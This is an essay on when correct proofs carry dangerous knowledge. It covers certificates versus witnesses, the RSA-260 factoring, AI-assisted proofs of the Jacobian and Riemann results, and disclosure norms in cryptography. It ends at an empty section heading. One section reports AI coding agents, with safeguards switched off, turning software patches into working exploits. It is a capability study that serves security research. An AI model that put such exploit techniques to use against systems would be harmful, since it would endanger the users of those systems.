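# Correct proofs that carry dangerous knowledge, and whether they can be checked without being shown

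## What a correct proof gives its reader

A proof establishes that a statement is true through steps a reader can check. Mathematicians publish nearly all of their proofs, and nearly all are harmless, but a few correct proofs also equip their readers to do harm. A proof that a cipher is weak may contain the procedure for breaking it, and the most direct proof that a program has a flaw is an input that makes the program crash. Cryptographers and security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. It now concerns artificial intelligence too, because AI systems have begun to find such results, and because one way to make an AI system's answers trustworthy is to require a proof with each one.

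### Why demand a proof from a machine

In ordinary software, a user who gives a program an input x and gets back an output y usually cannot tell whether y is right. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues therefore argue in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010) that programs should also return a piece of data w that proves y is the correct output for x. A separate program, the checker, reads x, y and w and accepts or rejects.

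Their introductory example is whether the points of a network can be sorted into two groups so that every link joins points from opposite groups. A conventional program answers yes or no, and the user has to believe it. A certifying program supports a "yes" with the sorting itself and a "no" with a loop that has an odd number of links. Points around a loop would have to alternate between the groups, which is impossible if the number of links is odd. The user can check either answer quickly, without knowing how the program found it or knowing the theorem that every unsortable network contains an odd loop.

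McConnell and colleagues hold that only certifying algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks. The approach guards against bugs in the program and mistakes in the underlying algorithm, because the checker deals only with the particular output. The checker is usually much simpler than the program, so it may be feasible to prove formally that the checker works even when it isn't feasible for the program. They were writing about algorithms such as those for graphs, but their argument does not depend on what produced the answer. If anything, it applies more strongly to a large neural network, which nobody can read line by line and which training may have pushed towards answers that only look right. With a certificate, the user has to trust only the checker, but for many problems nobody has yet found a suitable certificate.

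For mathematics in general, the checker is a program that verifies formal proofs. These are written in a language, such as Lean or Isabelle, whose rules are strict enough for a program to check every step.

### Certificate, witness and method

McConnell and colleagues use "certificate" and "witness" as synonyms, as many computer scientists do, but it is useful to distinguish them when harm is at issue. A certificate is any data that lets a checker quickly confirm that a statement is true. A witness is the object whose existence the statement asserts, such as the factors of a composite (non-prime) number or the input that crashes a program. A method is the general procedure that finds witnesses. A witness can normally serve as a certificate, but many certificates contain no witness, and neither has to reveal the method. Mehlhorn notes in the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms*, which share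 the survey's title, that one may keep the program secret and publish only the checker.

Finding a witness can be far harder than checking it. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, recalls how Frank Cole showed at a 1903 meeting of the American Mathematical Society that the 21-digit number 2^67 − 1 is composite. Cole worked out the number on the board, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same result. Finding the factors had taken "three years of Sundays", but the audience could check them in a few minutes without any spoken explanation.

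Pratt proved that primes have short certificates too. The certificate for a prime p supplies a number x whose powers leave remainders on division by p that are possible only if p is prime. It also supplies the prime factors of p − 1, each with its own certificate, and so on down to 2. The full certificate has at most 4 log₂ p lines. *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (Wimmer and Noschinski, 2013) gives a formal proof in Isabelle that every prime has such a certificate and that no other number does. A 2024 update applied this work to primes from two cryptographic standards.

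Someone who uses Pratt's certificate only to check whether p is prime also learns the complete factorisation of p − 1. In this case the extra information is nearly always harmless. But proofs generally reveal more than the truth of their conclusions, and any danger usually lies in that extra information.

### Four things a reader may gain

In a recent case, the possible gains came one at a time. RSA is an encryption scheme that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977. Each public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read messages encrypted with that key. In 1991 the inventors' company published a list of such products as a factoring challenge. Nobody factored one of them, the 260-digit RSA-260, until September 2026.

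The reader of a correct proof learns at least that the statement is true. This was no use for RSA-260, because everyone already knew that the company had made the number by multiplication and that it was therefore composite. In other cases, the fact alone is very useful. People who know that a flaw exists will keep searching for it long after people who only suspect one have given up.

A witness gives its reader an actual solution as well as proof that one exists. On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted 130 digits followed by the words "divides RSA-260". Anyone could confirm this with a single division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained, but the digits did not show how Lu had found them. Lu mentioned only "good old paper and pencil", and the magazine presumed that Lu had tried primes at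 random until one worked.

Lu's method, published on 9 September, showed that this guess was wrong. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), Lu had run the general number field sieve, the standard algorithm for factoring large numbers, for about 4,900 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), at an estimated cost of $414,000. So for six days the public had a correct, fully checked witness but no reliable idea how it was found. The difference matters because someone with the method can break any key of the same kind that they can afford to attack, while a witness breaks only one.

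A proof can also give its reader ideas that work outside it, such as a lemma, a change of viewpoint or a way of organising a computation. Lu's work contained no new algorithm, but its engineering, done with help from AI coding agents, cut the practical cost of the sieving stage to about a tenth of the best publicly known figure, by Lu's own estimate. Those savings are not specific to RSA-260. Ideas can also be reused for a different purpose. Derrick Lehmer published a test in 1927 for finding out whether a number is prime, and Pratt later used it to build certificates that convince others that a number is prime.

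An ordinary proof shows its reader that a statement is true and usually conveys something else as well. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without conveying anything else the verifier could not have computed alone.

### What each kind of result carries

How much a reader gains depends a great deal on what kind of result it is.

| Kind of result | The fact | A witness | A method | Reusable ideas |
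|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof (non-constructive) | Yes | No | No | Often |
| Constructive proof | Yes | Yes, or a recipe for one | Yes, though perhaps too slow to run | Often |
| Algorithm with a proof that it works | Yes | One for each input, on demand | Yes | Often |
| Counterexample | Yes: some general claim is false | Yes | Usually not | Sometimes |

A non-constructive existence proof shows that something exists without producing it. For example, a hash function turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of, say, 256 bits. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so two different files must share one. This proof is complete, but it doesn't help a forger find such a pair. With an actual pair, the forger could get one document signed and then present the other.

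A constructive proof supplies the object or a procedure for building it. This often makes it more dangerous than a nonconstructive proof, but a correct procedure can be too slow to be useful. Trying 2, then 3, then 4, and so on will eventually find a divisor of any composite number, but it is far too slow to break a 617-digit encryption key. How much a constructive proof helps an attacker therefore depends on the procedure's running time, which the proof's logical form does not determine.

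If an algorithm is practical, running time is no longer a worry. A reader can use it on one target after another without following the proof that it works. Some algorithms only answer yes or no, however. A primality test determines whether a number is prime, but need not find the factors of a composite number. This matters for RSA because key makers need to recognise large primes, and a test that also factored large numbers efficiently would break the system. Yes-or-no answers are not always safe, since enough of them can be combined to construct a witness.

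Counterexamples need particular care in security. Cole's factors are a harmless counterexample to an old conjecture of Marin Mersenne. But security claims tend to be universal: no input crashes this program, no forger can produce this signature. The direct way to refute such a claim is to exhibit the crashing input or the forged signature. So the most convincing evidence that a system is unsafe is often a working attack, even when the finder doesn't reveal how they found it.

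### Information hazards

The standard term for this risk, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition leaves aside the harm that false information can do, but it covers correct proofs. Three of the many types Bostrom lists apply to proofs.

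A data hazard is a danger posed by specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. This category includes witnesses and methods that are written out in full.

An idea hazard needs no such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to try to repeat it and succeed. On this view, even the bare fact, which seemed worthless for RSA-260, can be hazardous when people did not already assume it.

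An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm for one that works, and pointing at a promising spot shortens the search. *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* ("Has RSA-2048 been broken?") (路老闆, 2026) describes a similar case. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed findings to the government that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The agency did not name the algorithms, but by 5 December experts were guessing in the press that elliptic curves, a widely used alternative to RSA, might be involved. The guesses may be wrong, and officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the announcement set people looking in particular places even though it contained neither a witness nor a method.

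Bostrom says explicitly that the catalogue does not measure how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Calling a proof an information hazard means that it carries a risk, but it may still be well worth publishing. For example, the input that crashes a program is also what the program's maintainer needs to fix it.

### Two proofs that 91 is composite

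What a reader learns from a proof can depend heavily on the choice of certificate. For example, here are two ways to prove that 91 is composite.

One uses a theorem of Pierre de Fermat. If p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Were 91 prime, 2^90 would leave remainder 1 on division by 91. A reader can find the actual remainder by hand. Since 2^12 = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1, the power 2^12 leaves remainder 1, and so does its seventh power, 2^84. That leaves 2^6 = 64. The remainder is 64 and not 1, so 91 is not prime. (The test works in one direction only. A remainder of 1 would have proved nothing: 2^340 leaves remainder 1 on division by 341, and 341 is 11 × 31.)

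The other proof is 7 × 13 = 91.

Suppose someone's RSA public key consists of N = 91 and an exponent e = 5. To encrypt the message 2, a sender raises it to the fifth power and takes the remainder on division by 91, which is 32. The owner decrypts with a private exponent d = 29, since 32^29 leaves remainder 2 on division by 91. Dan Boneh, in a survey of RSA, calls d a trapdoor, because whoever holds it can easily undo the encryption. Anyone who knows the factors 7 and 13 can find d by computing 6 × 12 = 72 and then finding the number that, multiplied by 5, leaves remainder 1 on division by 72. That number is 29, since 5 × 29 = 145. Publishing 29 in place of the factors would be no safer, because anyone who knows both exponents can recover 7 and 13.

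So the factor pair reveals the key at once, and the remainder 64 does not. The number 91 only illustrates the contrast, because anybody can factor it in their head. The remainder also leaks a little information about the factors, since 64 − 1 = 63 shares the factor 7 with 91. This happens because 7 − 1 = 6 divides 91 − 1 = 90, a coincidence that almost never occurs with two large primes chosen at random.

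A modern RSA key uses a number of 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. Computing its Fermat remainder by repeated squaring, the method Pratt describes, takes at most about four thousand multiplications, which a computer finishes in well under a second. The remainder proves the number composite, which everyone already knew, so the key's owner loses nothing. Publishing the factors would prove the same statement but would also break the key. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that conventional computers have no known practical way to find the factors for a properly generated key, and according to 路老闆, no government, company or research team had announced a break as of 5 December 2026. Cole's number, 2^67 − 1, is an earlier example of the same difference. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is composite, using a test that yields no factors, and the factors were found 27 years later.

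The danger can thus depend on the certificate as well as on the statement it proves. A checker tests only whether the certificate establishes the statement, so it accepts both certificates for "91 is composite."

This is a problem for the plan to make AI systems prove their answers, because if any certificate the checker accepts will do, nothing requires a system to give the remainder rather than the factors. Good practice may even favour the factors. McConnell and colleagues ask that a certificate be simple to check and that the user easily understand why it proves the answer, and 7 × 13 meets both standards better than an argument from Fermat's theorem. A bare answer of "composite" would have disclosed less than the factors, though the user would have had less reason to trust it.

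A verified proof about a cipher is not necessarily dangerous. Rumours of broken encryption spread before the AI company Anthropic published findings in November 2026 on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, objects that a formally verified proof does not necessarily establish the security implications that people attribute to it. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, worked out those implications. It found that the new attack would need more computation than known attacks on the current standards, and concluded that the new attack was not a practical break.

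## How people turn a published result into a working technique

Once Lu had posted the factors of RSA-260, anybody could use them. Most published results take more work to apply. To use a theorem, an algorithm or a software fix, a reader normally has to understand it, adapt it to their own case, implement it, and find the money, hardware and time to run it. The attempt can fail at any of these steps.

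### The steps from text to capability

Here, understanding a result means knowing which of its parts are essential, well enough to change the others. A reader may fail to understand a text that is very long, relies on unfamiliar theory, or gives an answer without reasons. But a reader can skip this step if the text includes finished code, since many people run programs they couldn't explain.

Generalising matters when the reader's target differs from the published case. Lu's factors break only one key. An attack on a simplified cipher may depend on the simplification, in which case it fails on the full version.

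People who implement a published result have to supply the details that its proof leaves out. A theorem may show that a procedure finishes within a certain number of steps without specifying how to store the data or divide the work among a thousand processors.

A reader who has completed every other step may still lack the resources to use a result. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an efficient method for factoring numbers on a quantum computer. Specialists understand the method thoroughly, and it applies to every RSA key, but nobody has announced a quantum computer large enough to run it on the keys now in use.

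Progress at one step can make another easier. Lu's engineering, for example, made a decades-old algorithm cheaper to run. Better implementation can therefore make an old result usable by people who could not previously afford it, without any new mathematics.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map of three-dimensional space turns three numbers into three new ones, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, is non-zero at a point exactly when the map is reversible near that point. The Jacobian conjecture is that a polynomial map that is reversible near every point is also reversible as a whole.

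On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that refutes the Jacobian conjecture, and credited the company's model Claude Fable with work leading to it. The map consists of three short formulas in the complex numbers z₁, z₂ and z₃, one of which is 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. At the second point, for example, the formula above gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, which matches a coordinate of that output. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day.

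None of this explained where the formulas came from. The mathematician Terence Tao addressed that question a day later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. For a map of this degree, the determinant could contain roughly 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the example.

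Others had already explained the map in geometric terms, and Tao rewrote their explanation with as little advanced algebra as possible. His version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots. Any one of them can be the root of L, with the other two as the roots of Q, so three different pairs give the same product and the map as a whole is not reversible.

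It is still reversible locally if L and Q have no root in common, because a small change to the pair moves each root only slightly, so one can still tell which root of the product came from L. Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, however. Tao removes this ambiguity by requiring a quantity called the resultant to equal 1, which also guarantees that L and Q share no root.

However, the conjecture concerns maps of ordinary space, and these pairs form a four-dimensional set that is not equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao therefore takes a three-dimensional slice of the set. Apart from symmetries, there are three kinds of slice, and one kind is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. In suitable coordinates, multiplication restricted to a slice of that kind is the announced counterexample.

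Within a day, the bare counterexample had yielded an idea that other mathematicians can vary and reuse. But Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why that particular slice works, and the reconstruction does not establish how Fable reached the map. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried a more elementary approach and could explain which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but not the coefficients. The example also settles the conjecture in every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case is still open.

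How much a published witness reveals about the method used to find it depends on whether it has a structure that experts can recognise. The Jacobian map had such a structure. The prime factors of RSA-260 could hold no trace of Lu's method, because the company that made the number picked them long before Lu factored it. Someone who wants to publish a witness and keep the method private may be unable to tell whether the witness has a recognisable structure.

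### Seventeen million lines

An answer without an explanation may offer little protection, but perhaps an unreadable explanation offers more. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of it, again found with Claude. In a note quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge released a formal proof in Lean instead of a paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. One independent checking program accepted it in a little over three minutes and another in about 28.

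People fared much worse. Only one of the files contained any comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that Alpöge admitted to not yet being an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that the note's summary of them "might make zero sense". If length can keep people from using a proof, it should have kept them from using this one.

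It delayed them by days. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of 76,000 lines, 99.6% shorter than the original, and a more readable one of about 300,000. Most of the original length had little to do with the difficulty of the idea. Alpöge called the Lean code "full of garbage" in a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and said that an earlier figure of 250,000 pages for a written version had been a joke. ITHome reports that volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument used only 6.6% of it. Most of the rest developed background theory, much of which was missing from Lean's standard library.

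Shortening the proof still took more than deleting unused lines. The volunteers' automatic pruning removed at most 8%, and the pruned version never compiled. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long flat argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries and repackaged it, replacing some parts with new arguments. Claude wrote all the Lean code. Anthropic's staff had far more computing power than most readers, but may not have needed it. One outside developer commented that, by the time Anthropic's version came out, they had rebuilt about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines using an OpenAI model on a $100 subscription. The claim is unchecked, but it suggests that the cost was not prohibitive.

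Explanations followed nearly as fast. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the basic argument in 15 steps. It also describes two reconstructions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems did much of the work on both, and nobody has yet reviewed either in full. Rubinstein's longer account, written with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but left several intermediate results unproved, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

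On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note, written with ChatGPT's assistance, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains. Holtz proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if a certain weighted sum over the primes, sampled at fourth powers, stays below a given bound. A zero in the wrong place would make the sum exceed the bound. The note does not prove that the sum stays below it. That is the hardest part of the argument, and readers still have to go to the formal proof for it.

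In early December, mathematicians had an outline of the proof, but no human yet fully understood it, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, whose remark was reported in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The organisation Axiom Math had already announced an extension of the method to a wider family of functions on 29 November, nine days after the proof's release. The new formal proof passes the checker, but it assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that it states them correctly.

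A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would attract more effort than almost any other proof, because the problem is the most famous in mathematics. An obscure proof might well sit unread for years, but people who wanted a valuable attack would know about a proof that carried one.

### Why a formal proof is a poor hiding place

Formal proofs are long because they spell out steps that human readers supply for themselves. The ratio of the formal proof's length to the human version's is called the de Bruijn factor, and it is likely to be very large in some fields, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A formal proof's line count is therefore a poor guide to how much secret knowledge it contains. For example, Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 14 million lines long, in eleven days (*Calabi-Yau at 50*, 2026), but mathematicians had been able to read a proof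 of that theorem since the 1990s.

The completeness that a checker requires also makes a formal proof easier to translate into prose. *AIProver* (2026) reports that language models turn formal proofs into prose far more reliably than they turn prose into formal proofs. A formal proof states every hypothesis and names each fact it uses, so the model only has to put existing information into words. An earlier method, in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025), explains a Lean proof one step at a time and then summarises the explanations following the proof's structure. Other tools shorten proofs automatically, and *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that one of them more than halves proof length on competition problems.

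People have used such translations on new results. In January 2026 the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof that settled a problem of Paul Erdős, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents a readable version extracted with ChatGPT's help. A month later *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) gave a less encouraging account of the same task. Its authors had to work through the formal script and reconstruct the ideas themselves, because Lean code is written for a type-checker and doesn't explain the reasoning.

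Translations can also be wrong. *AIProver* finds that models mostly err by leaving things out or drifting from the original meaning. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that a verified Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying prose is correct, so readers could accept a false explanation of a true theorem. This is a serious problem for mathematicians, who want the explanation for its own sake. It would matter less to an attacker who extracts a procedure for breaking a cipher, because they can test it on a key of their own.

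A long proof slows down readers who want to understand a result, whether they are attackers or defenders, but not readers who only want to know that it is true. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured ten formal proofs that OpenAI had released and found that a person needs to read only 0.263% of the Lean text to see what they claimed, though judging whether one of those statements matched the original conjecture would still take a specialist days. A defender who must work out which systems a result endangers needs much more than the statement, and a proof nobody can read doesn't provide it.

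### What a patch reveals

Software offers better measurements, because a researcher can test whether an attack works. A patch that correctly fixes a flaw serves much like a proof, because it establishes that the old version was faulty. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) points out that the patch also identifies the region of code and the change that removed the fault. David Brumley and colleagues showed in 2008 that, in some settings, a program could compare the old and new versions and generate a working exploit (an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw).

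The fix for a software flaw often becomes public well before the warning. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 entries in the CVE list, the international catalogue of disclosed software flaws, that had a patch on the code-sharing site GitHub. For 97.1% of them, developers committed the fix before the flaw was disclosed in the catalogue. The median gap was 18 days and the mean 147. During that gap, anyone watching the code could study the change, while users had no detailed report explaining why they should update. The sample covers only open code with a linked patch, so it leaves out most commercial software.

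Commercial patches usually reach users as compiled programs, without readable source code. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could recover and exploit flaws from compiled programs alone. They built 100 tasks from real flaws in 53 widely used projects. Each agent received the old and new compiled versions, with no source code or description of the flaw, and a nominal budget of 1,000 calls to its model. The researchers counted a flaw as recovered if the agent produced an input that triggered the fault in the old version but not in the new one, and as exploited if the agent used the flaw to read a secret file on a separate machine running the old version.

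| Agent and model | Recovered the flaw | Exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

All three agents found the fault in most of the tasks, but they usually failed to implement an attack. When Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the programs with standard protective settings, Codex could exploit only two of the 20 it had exploited before.

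To measure the patch's contribution, the researchers gave Codex 20 of the tasks with and without the patched version. It succeeded on five (25%) with the patch and two (10%) without. This is the study's most relevant comparison because it isolates what the published fix added, but a difference of three tasks is weak evidence of how much the fix helped.

These results are a limited guide to real attacks. The developers had switched off the models' safeguards for the main experiments, so an ordinary customer might have met refusals. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) also describes refusals, as well as high running costs. The flaws were old and public, and a model may have seen some of them in training. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Success rates from different studies also can't be compared directly. *A Systematic Survey of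 Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that an early agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of one set of disclosed flaws. This doesn't show that the agent was better than Codex, which had a 20% success rate, because the tasks and the information supplied were different.

### Whether published exploit code leads to attacks

A working exploit on the internet makes most of this labour unnecessary. How soon one appears depends on which flaws are counted. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reviews a study by Householder and colleagues of 75,807 catalogued flaws, of which only 3,164 had public exploit code. The median time to publication of that code was two days, but a minority came so late that the mean was 91. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) looked only at serious flaws that had public exploit code and that attackers were known to have used, and found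 a median of 12 days after disclosure.

Attackers can be as quick. The same review cites Charrier and Weiner's analysis of 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 and used in attacks, which found an average time to exploitation of five days. Attackers had used 97 of the flaws as zero-days, before the public knew of them. Dates of first attack are hard to establish because victims and investigators rarely publish them.

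These intervals do not show whether publication caused an attack. Bilge and Dumitras tracked attacks before and after disclosure, using records from 11 million computers. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in secret, for 312 days on average, and found that the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude after disclosure. But somebody already had a working exploit for each of these flaws, so the rise shows how widely attacks can spread once a flaw is public. It does not show that readers built new exploits from the disclosure.

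*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found a very different pattern after Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws, in April 2026. Relative to Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The number that attackers exploited did not change, and the share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

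The two findings are compatible because Bilge and Dumitras counted attacks on each flaw, while Mosk counted the flaws that attackers used. Mosk attributes the result to the firms finding flaws that attackers had not yet discovered and fixing them as quickly as before. This is encouraging for disclosure accompanied by fixes, but Mosk did not test the release of exploit code. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches, and the Chinese firms worked under different disclosure rules.

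Much exploit code seems to go unused. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?*, a 2013 study, compared a public exploit database with records of real attacks and concluded that the database was an unreliable guide to which flaws attackers used. Defenders can use the code too. The tool in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* converts published exploits into rules for detecting attacks. Its evaluation covered 45 flaws, 37 of which had a published detection rule. For 33 of those 37, exploit code had been public for a median of 22 days before the first rule appeared. Both attackers and rule writers could have used the code in that time.

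Any simple comparison of flaws with and without public code has the same problem. Researchers prefer to write exploits for serious flaws in popular software, which attackers also prefer, so these flaws would attract more attacks even if nobody published anything. To separate the effect of publishing code from the effect of the flaw's appeal, a study would need similar flaws where code was released for only some, for reasons unrelated to that appeal. None of these studies has that.

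### The missing measurement for theorems

There is even less evidence for mathematical proofs. The Jacobian and Riemann cases show how quickly experts explained and extended a result, but neither gave anyone a target to attack. Patches are a closer comparison, but a patch points to a particular place in a program that the reader can run and test within minutes. Someone who reads a proof that a cipher is weak may still need months of engineering and more computing than they can afford. However, a general method could break every key of a given kind, while a patch exposes one flaw in one program.

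Researchers could measure this as in the experiment with and without the patch, by giving one group of people or AI agents only the statement of a theorem and another the full proof, then counting how many in each group produce a working attack on a test system. None of the studies above did this for a theorem. It would be hard to do well, because suitable theorems are few and the published proof may be in a model's training data. The model might also find a proof from the statement alone. In that case, withholding the proof would help little, and the result would change with each new model.

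## The case for publishing the full proof

Nobody has measured how much a published proof helps attackers. Cryptographers still routinely publish attacks on one another's systems, often with working code, knowing that attackers can read them. They favor openness because they think users have no good reason to trust a system until capable people have tried to break it and reported what they found.

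### Secret keys, public designs

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret. In 1949 Claude Shannon restated this as the assumption that the enemy knows the system.

Part of the reason is practical. Someone who loses a key can make a new one in seconds, but if a secret design leaks, its owners may have to replace every device that uses it. A design that thousands of engineers and operators have handled will probably leak eventually.

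Secrecy can also protect a weak design from criticism. Police and emergency services in many countries use a radio standard called TETRA, whose encryption algorithms the European standards body ETSI kept secret from the 1990s. Researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue extracted the algorithms from a radio, and in 2023 the company revealed that one algorithm reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which is short enough for an ordinary computer to try every key. The radios' buyers had no way to find this out for themselves. ETSI later published the algorithms.

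Kerckhoffs, however, was writing about designs, not attacks. A designer who follows his principle accepts that enemies will learn how the system works. It doesn't follow that someone who finds a flaw should explain it to everybody. That conclusion needs a further premise about where confidence in a cipher comes from.

### Why a security proof is not enough

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to show who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. Its designers supplied a proof that anyone who could forge a HAWK signature could also solve a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, an explanation by Claude, stresses that this proof is correct. The proof remained valid after the attack that ended HAWK's prospects in July 2026, because the attack showed only that the lattice problem was easier than the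 designers had estimated.

Most modern schemes come with a proof of this kind, known as a reduction. It shows that breaking the scheme is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem. Nobody can yet prove that the problem itself is hard, so cryptographers rely on a long record of failed attempts to solve it. But the mathematician Jeffrey Hoffstein warned in Quanta Magazine's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) that somebody might still find a new algorithm tomorrow.

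A record of failed attacks persuades outsiders only if they can judge how serious the attacks were. A company that tests its own cipher in private and reports no problems may have tested it badly. This is why the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose encryption standards much of the world uses, publishes candidate schemes and asks people to attack them. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, a message to NIST's public mailing list, Liu (2025) encouraged readers to try to break the candidates and to look for errors in their security proofs. The MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because nothing else would increase trust in it.

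Announcing only that the scheme is broken would warn users, but it would leave other designers guessing whether their own schemes share the flaw. In the paper that sets out the attack, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) state that the attack does not carry over to a related scheme, Falcon, and identify a family of number systems on which it fails. Other cryptographers can check both statements because they have the proof.

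### What readers find

Many published attacks are wrong, and readers often discover this quickly. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, describes a proposed quantum attack on lattices in which reviewers soon found a fatal flaw. There were several similar cases in 2026. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) reports that two experts confirmed fatal errors in a paper that claimed to break four schemes. One error was that the paper's attack on ML-KEM, an encryption standard, tried to compute a quantity that doesn't depend on the secret key, so even a correct result would reveal nothing about the key.

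HAWK itself was the target of a mistaken attack, which Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) submitted to a public archive on 25 June. By 5 July they had added a note conceding that they had miscounted certain mathematical objects and that their main algorithm was apparently much slower than they had thought. They thanked HAWK's designers, among others, for responding to the work.

A third refutation concerned Daniel Simon's claim of a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry responded in August with a proof that the algorithm itself cannot work, so no repair of Simon's analysis could save it. If Simon had shown the claim only to a few officials, they might have abandoned sound encryption because of it.

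This benefit is smaller, but not absent, for the proofs that AI systems now produce in Lean, because a checker has already ruled out most errors of reasoning. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that such proofs are very sensitive to the wording of the theorem, which experts often have to check.

Readers improve correct attacks as well. In 2022 researchers published an attack that broke SIKE, another candidate for a NIST standard, in about an hour on a laptop. Quanta Magazine reports that another expert soon cut this to ten minutes for the low-security version and broke the high-security one in a couple of hours. Within weeks, more general attacks made it unlikely that anyone could rescue the underlying method.

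Readers' improvements to the attack were useful because SIKE was still a candidate scheme, and its designers quickly learned that they should give it up. But those improvements did not strengthen the defence, and they would have made the damage worse if SIKE had been protecting bank transfers at the time.

### From full disclosure to coordinated disclosure

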